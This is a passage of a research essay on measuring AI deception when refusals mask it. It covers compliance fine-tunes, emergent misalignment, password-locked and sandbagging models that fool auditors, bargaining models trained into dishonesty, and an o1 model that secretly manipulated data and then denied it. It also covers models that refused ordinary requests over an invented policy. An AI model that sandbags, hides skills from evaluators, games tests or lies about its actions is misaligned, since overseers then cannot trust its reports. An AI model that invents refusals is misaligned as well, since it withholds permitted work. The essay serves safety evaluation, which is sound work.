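The standard model almost never refused, so removing its safeguards could hardly raise the attempt rate. The comparison therefore mostly isolates *s*, the success of the attempts, which barely changed. Costello and colleagues estimate a 1.7-point difference between the two models when promoting, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 3.9, which still allows for a modest gain of up to about a third of the standard model's effect. The two experiments also used separately recruited participants, so differences between the groups could have hidden or exaggerated a change.

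More surprisingly, the bottom row of the table shows that the altered model made false claims more than twice as often as the original when arguing against a conspiracy theory, where the truth was usually on its side. The increase was smaller when it was promoting one. This looks like an off-target effect of the fine-tune, a general loss of accuracy or care, but it might also reflect the different theories that the two groups of participants chose, or errors by the model that checked the facts. An evaluator who counted lies would conclude that the fine-tune had made the model more deceptive, even though measuring beliefs would show little change.

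GPT-4o may have been the wrong model for finding out what abilities refusals hide. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues used four newer models as released, again allowing them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro promoted the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations. It openly refused in 16% and argued against the theory it was supposed to promote in 62%, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

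Scoring refusals as zero would badly misrepresent a model like that, because it refuses by doing the opposite of the task. Another of the experiments allows a rough calculation of how much this matters. Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and it then attempted to promote the theory in 85.2% of conversations. In the rest, belief fell by 14.4 points, so *s0* was −14.4. The overall average was a rise of 4.55 points. Solving the earlier formula for *s* gives

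s = (4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

If a fine-tune had made the model attempt every conversation without changing its skill, the average should have risen from 4.55 to about 7.8, assuming the refused conversations would have gone as well as the others. The same fine-tune would presumably make a much larger difference to GPT-5.2, but Costello and colleagues tested that model only as released.

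### Emergent misalignment

A fine-tune can also change how a model answers questions unrelated to the training data. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with deliberate security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) have since reproduced emergent misalignment in other settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects like health, law and car maintenance, and each kind of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned. They count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes something illegal or unethical.

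They explain the effect in terms of characters. In its first stage of training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains and sarcastic commentators. Such characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice can strengthen them, along with their other habits. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, the tool Khindkar and Povarova used to break activations into features. One feature was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

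OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, found that training on bad advice also weakens features linked to the helpful assistant. The feature that lost the most activity normally marks the start of the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models. Suppressing it in the original model did much less to cause misalignment, so the feature seems to protect against misalignment, but its loss doesn't seem to be the main cause.

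A compliance fine-tune differs from training on bad advice because its answers give users what they asked for, whereas bad advice harms a user who asked in good faith. The fine-tune could plausibly still have some of the same effect, because answers that cheerfully help with a crime might also be more likely to come from a villain than from an assistant.

### What happened to a helpful-only model

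The nearest evidence comes from a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied. They did not remove its refusals themselves, because its developers had already filtered refusals out of its training data and rewarded it for answering every query, including harmful ones. Before any further training, 7% of its answers to 44 questions meant to bring out misalignment were misaligned.

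In about half of these answers, the model urged suicide on a user who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Most of the others were insults or reckless instructions that nobody had asked for. The answers weren't signs of general malice. Wang and colleagues suspect they were a side effect of training the model to answer everything, including requests for cruel insults and for instructions on self-harm. If so, learning to comply with harmful requests taught the model to volunteer harm in a few similar situations.

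Further training could make this worse even when the data looked innocent. After fine-tuning on some harmless human-written datasets, or on examples of reward hacking, the misalignment score rose to as much as three times its original level, or roughly 21%. (Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program.) The bad answers were still mostly of the same few types. Other good datasets left the score about the same or lowered it. Wang and colleagues didn't explore the cause and don't know whether other models would do the same, so the result is tentative. Evaluators still have reason to recheck a helpful-only model after any further training, including a harmless fine-tune to teach it the format of a game.

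Their results on reward hacking matter more for deception. They fine-tuned the standard, safety-trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheated its tests. The resulting model behaved more deceptively on other evaluations, even though it scored 0% on the 44 questions, which would normally suggest that its character hadn't changed. It more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its goal. A version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning changed in the same two ways.

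So a fine-tune can make a model more deceptive without making it give the shocking answers that people associate with emergent misalignment. A compliance fine-tune contains no cheating at code, so it may not have this effect. But an evaluator who checks a fine-tuned model only with the standard misalignment questions could miss a change that would distort its deception score. Looking at the activations might reveal such a change, since the feature for morally questionable characters was more active in the GPT-4o trained to cheat at code than in a model trained on honest code.

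### Incoherent answers and automated judges

Fine-tuning can also leave a model unable to answer some questions sensibly, and automated judges may wrongly count this as bad behaviour. In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported that small models fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions, where the right answer is a single letter, tended to answer everything that way, including questions from safety tests. The judge model Llama Guard often labelled these replies unsafe, even though a reply of "C" to a request for help with a crime is useless.

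In the most accurate version of Qwen-3-8B trained on these questions, the share of replies that the judge considered harmful rose from 7% to 36%. In Qwen-3-4B it rose from 27% to 49%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge was mistaking a lack of capability for a lack of safety, though anyone who saw only these numbers would think that the fine-tune had removed the models' safeguards.

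These were harmless fine-tunes of small models. A compliance fine-tune on full written answers is less likely to cause the same problem, but one on game moves such as votes and room numbers might, because those answers are also very short. A model that babbles in meetings will probably lose, which looks like a lack of skill, but it might score well on Bauer's concealment measure because nobody could guess its role.

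Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model. High perplexity often means the text is garbled. Perplexity doesn't detect fluent replies that make no sense in the game, so someone should also read a sample of the transcripts.

### When an upper estimate is all that's needed

An evaluator might argue that these side effects don't matter if the aim is only to measure how well the model could deceive at its best. Suppose a compliance fine-tune makes a model nasty, and the model then wins 60% of its games as the Impostor. A malicious user who repeated the training probably wouldn't mind the nastiness, and might even prefer it, so a safety case about misuse can use the 60% figure without adjusting for it.

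I think this is right about high scores but not low ones, because a changed character can also make a model worse at deceiving. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the feature for morally questionable characters in GPT-4o, the misaligned answers read like those of a comically evil villain. An Impostor who talks like that will be voted out at the first meeting. A fine-tuned model could also lose because it writes worse, as the trivia ratings of the smaller Llama models suggest. Its score is therefore only a lower bound on how well the model can deceive, unless the evaluator has reason to think that no other alteration would do better.

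An evaluator could run the game with an ablated model and a few different compliance fine-tunes, then keep the highest score. These alterations have different side effects, so they are unlikely to all damage the same skill. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five versions each have a true win rate of 50% and play 100 games, the best of them will win about 56% on average through luck alone. Rerunning the winning version on fresh games removes most of this bias.

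Changes to the model's character matter much more when the evaluator wants to know how much skill the refusals were hiding. A fine-tune that weakens the model's habit of speaking as a helpful assistant might also make it lie more convincingly. An upper estimate of the model's skill should include that gain, but the gain doesn't show that the original model would have lied as well if it had only agreed to take part. The training examples may also have taught the model some of the skill, which is a separate problem. The altered model's attempt rate doesn't predict how often the released model will deceive either, because the fine-tune changed the tendencies that determine how often a model tries.

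## Models trained to hide a skill

When a model deceives better after fine-tuning, evaluators can't easily tell whether the training recovered an existing skill or taught a new one. For skills other than deception, researchers have avoided this problem by building models with a hidden ability they already know about.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when a password appears in the prompt. They then fine-tuned these models without the password, and a few good examples were usually enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Later work found that such fine-tuning can improve even models that hide nothing, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that a model was hiding a skill.

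### How to lock a skill

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the capability itself isn't reasonable. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from evaluators who don't know any prompt that works.

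To lock a skill, the researchers train a capable model on examples that pair prompts containing a password with strong answers, and all other prompts with answers from a much weaker model. In the coding experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion whenever the password was missing.

Without the password, the locked model tries the problem and gives the kind of wrong answer that a weaker model would give. This is more like a quiet refusal than an open one. The model's score with the password shows how much skill there is to recover.

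### What unlocks it

The main experiments covered coding, competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and explaining bugs in code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, but the multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. A one-letter answer carries less information than a worked solution, and a model can memorise it more easily.

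Training the locked models on one area of mathematics also recovered their skill in the other areas, about as well as training on all of them did. This often held even when each area had its own password.

Poor demonstrations were much less effective. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. On the bug explanations, even training on correct reference answers left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate their style well. Training on answers from the strong model that the locked model had originally learned from nearly closed that gap.

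Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell good answers from bad but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the coding skill. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating the 1-billion-parameter model, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward.

One result suggests that a lock can be quite fragile. In two of the four tasks, the locked model improved slightly when it was trained on the weak model's poor answers. Those answers can't have taught it much, so the training must have weakened the lock.

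### Models with nothing to hide also improve

Evaluators don't normally know whether a model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could find out. A red team prepared five models, two locked and three benign, and a blue team had to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

Both locked models were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar underperformed on most tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking puzzles. Oak's "password" was a tiny change in the prompt's indentation.

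The blue team used transcripts, prompts and activation readings, but classified only one of the five models correctly. Prompting was especially misleading, since even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the scores of benign models. The team was 95% confident that a model called Yew was underperforming, but Yew was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing.

The blue team did slightly better once it could train the models. For each task, it fine-tuned a model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. This restored Cedar's performance, which revealed that the model was locked. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking puzzles, but later tests showed that it would have worked there too.

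However, the same training raised a benign model's score by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and the blue team went on wrongly suspecting that model. An unaltered Llama-3.1-8B also gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing deliberate underperformance may be easier than detecting it. (The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which would have inflated the gains of every model somewhat.)

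Even for a model that really is locked, the size of the gain can be misleading. Oak improved by about 35 points on the hacking puzzles after one demonstration, but the password restored only 13. The other 22 points might be new skill, or old skill that the password didn't bring out because the red team's training may have weakened the model even with the password. So testing with the password doesn't always show everything a model could do before the fine-tune.

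Training the two locked models to give helpful answers to harmful requests, much as a compliance fine-tune does, reduced refusals to nearly zero. But neither model recovered any of its hidden performance, and most scores got worse. Taylor and colleagues note that this kind of training had unlocked models in earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), but those studies often used training data much closer to the tests.

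This makes sense, because the locked models weren't refusing in the first place. So an evaluator could remove every refusal from a model, see no rise in its deception score, and wrongly conclude that it has no hidden skill.

When a model hides a skill only on a narrow set of tasks, it is also hard to restore that skill by training on other tasks. Training Cedar on a science question improved its hacking by 17 points, but training Oak on tasks other than hacking barely improved its hacking. Similarly, if a model held back only in games of deception, training it on unrelated tasks might not restore its ability to deceive.

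### Bargainers trained for profit

Training can also produce the behaviour an evaluator is looking for. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain more profitably. A buyer and a seller exchanged messages and price offers, each with a private price limit. The trained side's reward was its share of the gap between the two limits, or zero if there was no deal, and the researchers never rewarded lying.

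Each run below trained only one side, and the training algorithms were GRPO and CISPO. The price change is a fraction of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, so a fall helps the buyer and a rise helps the seller. GPT-5.2, which could see both limits, rated honesty from 0 to 4. Each row covers the setting used in training, where only the trained side knew the other's limit.

| Trained side | Algorithm | Change in price | Change in trained side's honesty |
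|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

The buyer and the seller each got better prices and became less honest after training. The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer usually lost money on a deal, though the two sides reached far fewer deals. When the researchers trained the buyer, the untrained seller's honesty fell by no more than 0.12, which suggests most of the change came from the training.

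It is less clear that the models became better liars. In one example, a version trained in both roles played a seller and asked $7.00 for salt, above the buyer's limit of $6.17, while saying it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties". Before training, the model wrote nearly the same message but asked for $5.50. The judge rated the seller's honesty 2 out of 4 before training and 0 after. A high price isn't a lie by the stricter definition in PieArena, the negotiation benchmark described earlier, so the judge may partly have been penalising greed.

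Another comparison suggests that dishonesty contributed little to the better prices. When the researchers trained the CISPO buyer on its raw profit instead of a ranking of its attempts, its honesty fell only half as much, by 0.18, but the buyer kept most of its price advantage (−0.40 compared with −0.46). The best evidence of more effective deception is that untrained buyers became more trusting of the GRPO seller, by 0.46 on a separate scale from 0 to 4. They became no more trusting of the CISPO seller, which had lost more honesty.

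Refusal can't explain much of this change, since the untrained models tested nearly always reached a deal and often misled each other. But Qwen3-8B might already have sometimes bargained hard, in which case the training reward only made an existing behavior more common.

The type of training doesn't establish whether a skill was recovered or newly created. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour that the original model could already produce, especially when a constraint keeps the model close to the original. Training on good demonstrations, however, can teach behaviour that the model would never have produced by itself. Greenblatt and colleagues could tell that reinforcement learning had recovered a coding skill because they had hidden it themselves, whereas in the bargaining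 study nobody knew beforehand what the model could do.

### Why a lie is harder to demonstrate

Unlike the correctness of a proof, the success of a lie can depend on the listener. So can the success of persuasion. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports an effect of +0.39 when Gemini 3.1 tried to persuade GPT-5.4 Mini and −0.45 when it tried to persuade Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 also had positive effects on GPT-5.4 Mini and negative ones on Sonnet. A conversation that looks like an excellent demonstration with one listener could therefore be a terrible one with another.

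This matters because good demonstrations made the locked models so easy to unlock. An evaluator who wants to teach deception by example needs convincing lies, and would probably get them from people or another model. If those lies are mediocre, the fine-tuned model may become a mediocre liar even if it could do much better, just as the models trained on Llama 7B's answers performed below their full ability.

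Training could reward the model when a listener believes it, which would avoid the need for demonstrations. But this works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model attempts to deceive in 5% of runs and succeeds in 30% of those, so only 1.5% of runs earn a reward. Removing refusals first would raise that to 30% if the success rate stayed the same, so a compliance fine-tune could make the later training far more effective. The drawback of training against one listener is that the model learns that listener's particular weaknesses.

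Researchers could train a model to hide a skill at deception, then check whether they can recover it. They would first need a model that deceives well, and would have to test it on a variety of listeners to confirm this. Success would show that the method can recover a skill at lying that was trained into a model. It wouldn't show that ordinary models have a similar skill hidden behind their refusals. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the related point that training a model to deceive can show that it is capable of deception and that the deception persists, but not that it came up with the strategy by itself.

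A lock also differs from ordinary safety training, so it is hard to say which is easier to undo. Most of the locked models learned a simple rule late in training, shortly after practising the hidden skill, and both facts probably make the skill easier to recover. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the total was still small. A real model may never have been specially trained to deceive, so a few examples might not bring out that skill as readily.

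On the other hand, refusal training doesn't usually teach a model to imitate a weaker one convincingly. When a model openly declines to lie, the evaluator can at least see where the problem is. The red team trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

### Signs that a skill was already there

If a model deceives much better after only a few examples, it probably already knew how to deceive. But one example can also teach a model all it needs for a narrow task. In the auditing game, a single demonstration of noughts and crosses raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. An Impostor could likewise learn a winning alibi from one example if the Crewmates always believed it.

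Counting examples is crude in any case. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprised it is by the correct answer, in bits. They add up these values and subtract the surprise that would remain if the finished model saw the same number of new examples:

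EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at example i, and L is the finished model's average surprise on new examples.

Suppose two models train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and end at 0.1 bits. One reaches 0.1 after two questions, so its total loss is 2 × 1 + 98 × 0.1 = 11.8 bits and its EDL is 11.8 − 100 × 0.1 = 1.8 bits. The other improves steadily and averages 0.55 bits per question, so its EDL is 55 − 10 = 45 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the first learned far less from the examples, which makes it more likely that it already had the skill.

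So far, only theory and toy models support this measure. Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can resolve many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, and that learning the answer format can affect the early results. Deception adds another problem, because the measure tracks how well a model predicts the words in its examples, and a model could get better at predicting one liar's favourite phrases without deceiving people more often.

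A rise in deception after training on data that contains no lies would also be encouraging, but not sufficient, evidence that the model already had the skill. The model would have no lies to copy, but it could still work out a new strategy from the reward alone. In the bargaining study, the reward depended only on profit, yet the trained models became less honest. Demonstrations without any lies can also have unexpected effects. For example, a GPT-4o model became more deceptive after learning to cheat at coding tests.

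Gains on unseen games would rule out memorisation, but they wouldn't prove that a model had been hiding a skill, because newly taught skills can transfer too. The researchers trained the bargaining sellers only on the case where the seller knows the buyer's limit but the buyer doesn't know the seller's, yet the sellers also got higher prices in the other three cases. Training on a coding problem raised the unaltered Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning score by 10 points, although that model wasn't hiding a skill. A lack of transfer doesn't rule out a hidden skill either, since Oak had one and practice on other tasks didn't reveal it.

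A model may also relearn an old skill faster than it would learn a new one. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes models that had learned to write stories with a twist and then stopped doing so after further training. They relearned the skill from far fewer examples than a comparison model needed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which researchers fine-tune a random fraction of the parameters and divide the resulting score by the score from fine-tuning all of them. A ratio well above that of similar models without the behaviour would suggest that the model needed only a small adjustment.

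Both tests need a comparison model that lacks the skill. That is feasible for an unusual story format, but any capable language model has been trained on many lies and accounts of people who believed them. An evaluator could compare models that are better or worse at deception, but probably couldn't find a capable one that had learned nothing about it.

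## Closed models and the versions evaluators are given

The developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights private, so outsiders can't delete a refusal direction from them. A developer can make a similar comparison by giving the same test to the model and to a version trained without the usual safety training. OpenAI has published a few such comparisons for games of deception. Outside evaluators can test only the versions the developer gives them.

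### OpenAI's paired scores

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and safeguards. In the September 2024 card for its reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI (2024) reported scores on MakeMePay, the con-artist game, and MakeMeSay, the codeword game, both with and without safety training. Its December card (OpenAI, 2024) added the full o1. GPT-4o played the target throughout.

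| Measure | Model | Without safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | o1-mini | 14.8% | 0.7% |
| MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | o1-preview | 25.8% | 11.6% |
| MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | o1 | 24% | 27% |
| MakeMePay: share of available money taken | o1-mini | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| MakeMePay: share of available money taken | o1-preview | 4.6% | 3.2% |
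| MakeMePay: share of available money taken | o1 | 5% | 4% |
| MakeMeSay: games won | o1-mini | 48.1% | 38.9% |
| MakeMeSay: games won | o1-preview | 49.8% | 49.0% |

OpenAI trains its "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" versions differently after the first stage, although the names suggest one model at two points in training. The *o3-mini system card* describes the pre-mitigation version as actively trained to be helpful and not to refuse, even when the answer would be unsafe. That makes it a helpful-only model, and some of the differences in the table may come from its separate training.

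The September scores for o1-preview also come from a version that wasn't quite finished. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the helpful-only version scored 38.4%, the near-final version 28.4% and the final one 41.4%. Someone who saw only the first two figures might have concluded that safety training had made the model ten points worse at coding. For the December card, OpenAI repeated MakeMePay with the final o1-preview and a newer GPT-4o as the target. It again found that safety training significantly reduced the payments, so the drop in that game wasn't just a result of testing an unfinished version.

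### How much of the change was refusal

OpenAI attributes the lower MakeMePay scores mainly to refusals. It has the transcripts, so it is probably right, but it doesn't report how often each version attempted the task (the attempt rate *a*) or how well each did when it tried (the success rate *s*).

A model that refuses to play the con artist presumably collects nothing, so the payments give a rough estimate of how often the safety-trained models attempted the task. If the helpful-only versions attempted every run, and safety training changed only how often the models refused, then the safety-trained o1-mini attempted about 5% of runs (0.7 / 14.8) and o1-preview about 45% (11.6 / 25.8).

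Measured by money, the figure for o1-preview is different, about 70% (3.2 / 4.6). Refusals alone should reduce both measures in the same proportion, but the average payment rose from about $18 to $28. That rise would be about two standard errors even if individual payments varied as widely as possible. Safety training probably also changed how o1-preview played, perhaps by making it ask for larger sums.

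Style can matter a lot in this game. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* reports that GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model tested, by asking for two or three dollars. The deep research model received payments less often but took the most money, 21% of the total available.

A loss of general persuasiveness doesn't explain the fall in payments. In ChangeMyView, another test from the September card, models replied to opinions posted on Reddit, and human raters scored their replies alongside replies by people. A reply by the helpful-only o1-preview had a 75.7% chance of outscoring a random human reply, and safety training raised this to 81.8%. For o1-mini the figure barely changed, from 68.4% to 69.5%.

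For the full o1, safety training made no clear difference to how often the con worked, since the three-point rise in payments is only about one and a half standard errors. But the model refused to write political messages for a different persuasion test, because OpenAI had added refusals for political persuasion. The December card therefore gives only the helpful-only version's result, a win rate of 47.1% against GPT-4o. A model can evidently refuse one persuasion test entirely and still play a con artist in another, so evaluators can't assume that an attempt rate from one test will apply to another.

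The helpful-only version of o3-mini, from early 2025, received payments in 79% of MakeMePay conversations and took 9% of the money. OpenAI reports that safety training lowered both figures.

### A game that models don't refuse

MakeMeSay is a more useful comparison for measuring skill. OpenAI says that asking a model to play this game doesn't violate its policies, so safety training should add few refusals. The o1-preview scores differ by less than a point, which fits this explanation. Removing the released model's refusals would probably leave its score close to 49%.

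The score for o1-mini fell by nine points, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. OpenAI played 32 games per codeword but doesn't say how many codewords it used. With as few as ten, the drop would be more than two standard errors. Safety training may have made o1-mini slightly worse at the game or made it hold back without openly refusing.

OpenAI later stopped making this comparison. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its MakeMeSay games, and OpenAI left out the helpful-only version because the model doesn't refuse the task. The o1-mini result shows why that is a risky shortcut, since a score can change even when open refusals aren't the obvious cause.

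Refusals affect scores far more in biology. On questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, the helpful-only GPT-4.5 scored between 0% and 59%, depending on the stage. The released version scored 0% on all five because it refused to answer, so its scores don't measure what it knows. The MakeMePay scores of o1-preview are somewhat less misleading, and its MakeMeSay scores are hardly misleading at all, presumably because a word game looks much less like a forbidden request.

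A helpful-only version can also understate what a model can do. On a set of tasks that models carry out independently on a computer, the helpful-only GPT-4.5 scored 25% and the released version scored 40%. The released version may have had more or better training in other respects. An evaluator who tested only the helpful-only version for deception could miss a similar improvement, so testing both versions is safer.

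Developers can also put more effort into one version than the other. In a hacking test described in OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, the researchers adjusted the settings and tools for the helpful-only model when it had no web access, but not for the other models. This makes sense for finding the highest possible score, but the difference between the two versions' scores then includes the effect of the adjustments.

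### What an outsider may receive

The table lists the main kinds of access. A developer can combine them, and each leaves something that could still lower a deception score.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What could still lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Reword the task, add tools, repeat runs | Filters and trained refusals |
| A fine-tuning service | Train the model on chosen examples without seeing its weights | Limits on the training data, filters, side effects of the training |
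| Filters switched off | See replies that a filter would have blocked | Trained refusals |
| A helpful-only model | Run the game with few refusals | Weaker or different training |
| Full weights | Ablate, fine-tune and read activations | Damage from the alteration, or too little elicitation |

A fine-tuning service can remove refusals nearly as well as access to the weights. Kowal and colleagues used one to remove nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals to argue for harmful views. But the developer decides which models it offers for fine-tuning and what training data it accepts. Evaluators also can't see the activations, so they can't check whether the training strengthened features linked to bad behaviour.

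Switching off the filters doesn't make the model itself refuse less often, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The December card separates safeguards inside the model, such as safety training, from those in the surrounding system, such as classifiers that warn about or block unsafe use. These classifiers are separate programs that read the user's prompt or the model's reply.

Suppose a model refuses to deceive in 60 out of 100 runs, and a filter blocks 20 of the remaining 40. Removing the filter doubles the number of attempts that get through, from 20 to 40, but the model still refuses in the other 60 runs. Removing the filter would probably help even less in a hidden-role game, because a false alibi is unlikely to set off a filter designed to catch weapons or hacking.

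Access to the model's chain of thought can also show why the model didn't do the task. OpenAI used an automated monitor to check about 102,000 replies for deception and found 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one, a user asked for a study plan for a university application. In its reasoning, the model compared this to "doping", but it told the user only that it couldn't help. An evaluator who saw just the reply couldn't have known the reason. OpenAI cautions that a chain of thought may not faithfully reflect what the model is doing, so it is useful evidence of the reason but doesn't prove it.

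### What outside testers have had

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, tested the o1 models for OpenAI in September 2024. Four of the tasks required the model to exploit, maintain or create false beliefs in others. According to the September card, o1-preview could pass these at medium difficulty, while o1-mini and GPT-4o could pass only at the easy level. Apollo made only a modest effort to elicit the models' abilities, so these results are best read as minimum levels of skill.

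For the December card, Apollo gave the full o1 a goal and then let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else. The model secretly manipulated data to serve its own goal in 19% of runs. When Apollo questioned it afterwards, it denied this or made up an explanation in 99% of those cases. GPT-4o never manipulated the data.

Apollo didn't need a helpful-only model to show that o1 would deceive, because the task contained no explicit request to lie that o1 could refuse. GPT-4o's zero is harder to interpret, since the model may have been incapable of the manipulation, been unwilling to do it, or not thought of it. Apollo couldn't see o1's full chain of thought and had to prompt the model for short summaries of its reasoning.

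Too little time or technical information can limit an evaluation as much as refusals can. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and had to finish by 9 September. It later had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5. When it tested the full o1, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, from causes such as incorrect use of the tools. OpenAI hadn't told it which tool formats the model had trained on. These tests didn't measure deception, but in a deception game the same problems could make a model look like a poor liar when it only misunderstood the controls.

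OpenAI has given outside experts helpful-only models to test for other dangers. Ten specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons held 123 conversations with the helpful-only o3-mini, and OpenAI reports that they rated 54 of the conversations medium risk. Red teamers (people who look for ways to make a model misbehave) also had several versions of the o1 models at different stages of safety training. Among other things, they examined deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's. With that kind of access, they could have compared deception before and after safety training, but OpenAI's system cards contain no paired deception scores from them.

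### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has a particular reason to test the model without refusals, because users will be able to remove the refusals themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous abilities.

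The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, it may have added slightly to what was already possible in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Besides removing refusals, this training may have taught gpt-oss new skills. As with other fine-tunes, the result is therefore better for estimating risk than for measuring what the original model could already do. The estimate also depends on whether OpenAI trained the model at least as well as a determined attacker would. OpenAI presumably has more expertise than most attackers, but attackers can keep trying for years after the release.

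The study covers neither deception nor persuasion. The model's weights are now public, so outsiders could remove its refusals and test it for both themselves. They can't do this with a closed model like o3, so the developer would have to run the tests or provide suitable access.

### European rules on outside evaluation

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security, which the Commission says is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations outside Europe.

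According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign up to the relevant chapter of the code must have independent external evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if it can't find a suitably qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, which depends partly on whether the two models perform similarly on benchmarks.

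Refusals could make comparisons of benchmark scores misleading. Model A from the earlier example scored 0.186 because it refused most runs. A second model that always attempts to deceive and succeeds 18.6% of the time would get the same score. The two would look equally safe on that benchmark, but A's score could rise to about 0.60 if someone removed its refusals, while the second model's score wouldn't rise because it never refuses. Comparing the helpful-only versions would be more likely to reveal this difference.

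According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can take enforcement action, including requesting access to models, from 2 August 2026. The value of that access for testing deception would depend on which version of a model the Commission received and whether its evaluators could alter it.

### The case for wider access, and the risks

The main argument for giving outsiders more access is that developers otherwise choose the version, run the test and report the result. The blogger thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that, for its December system card, OpenAI largely didn't test the version of o1 it released. He also thought many of the scores were too low to take seriously as a measure of what o1 could do. An independent evaluator with access to both versions could have checked his complaints.

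METR warns in its section of the GPT-4.5 card that testing only a finished model supports only limited assurances about safety. It suggests that stronger assurances may require testing models during development and checking whether they underperform on purpose. In one of Apollo's tests, which used multiplication questions, GPT-4.5 sometimes underperformed on purpose, though less consistently than o1. A helpful-only version wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, as the locked models described earlier show.

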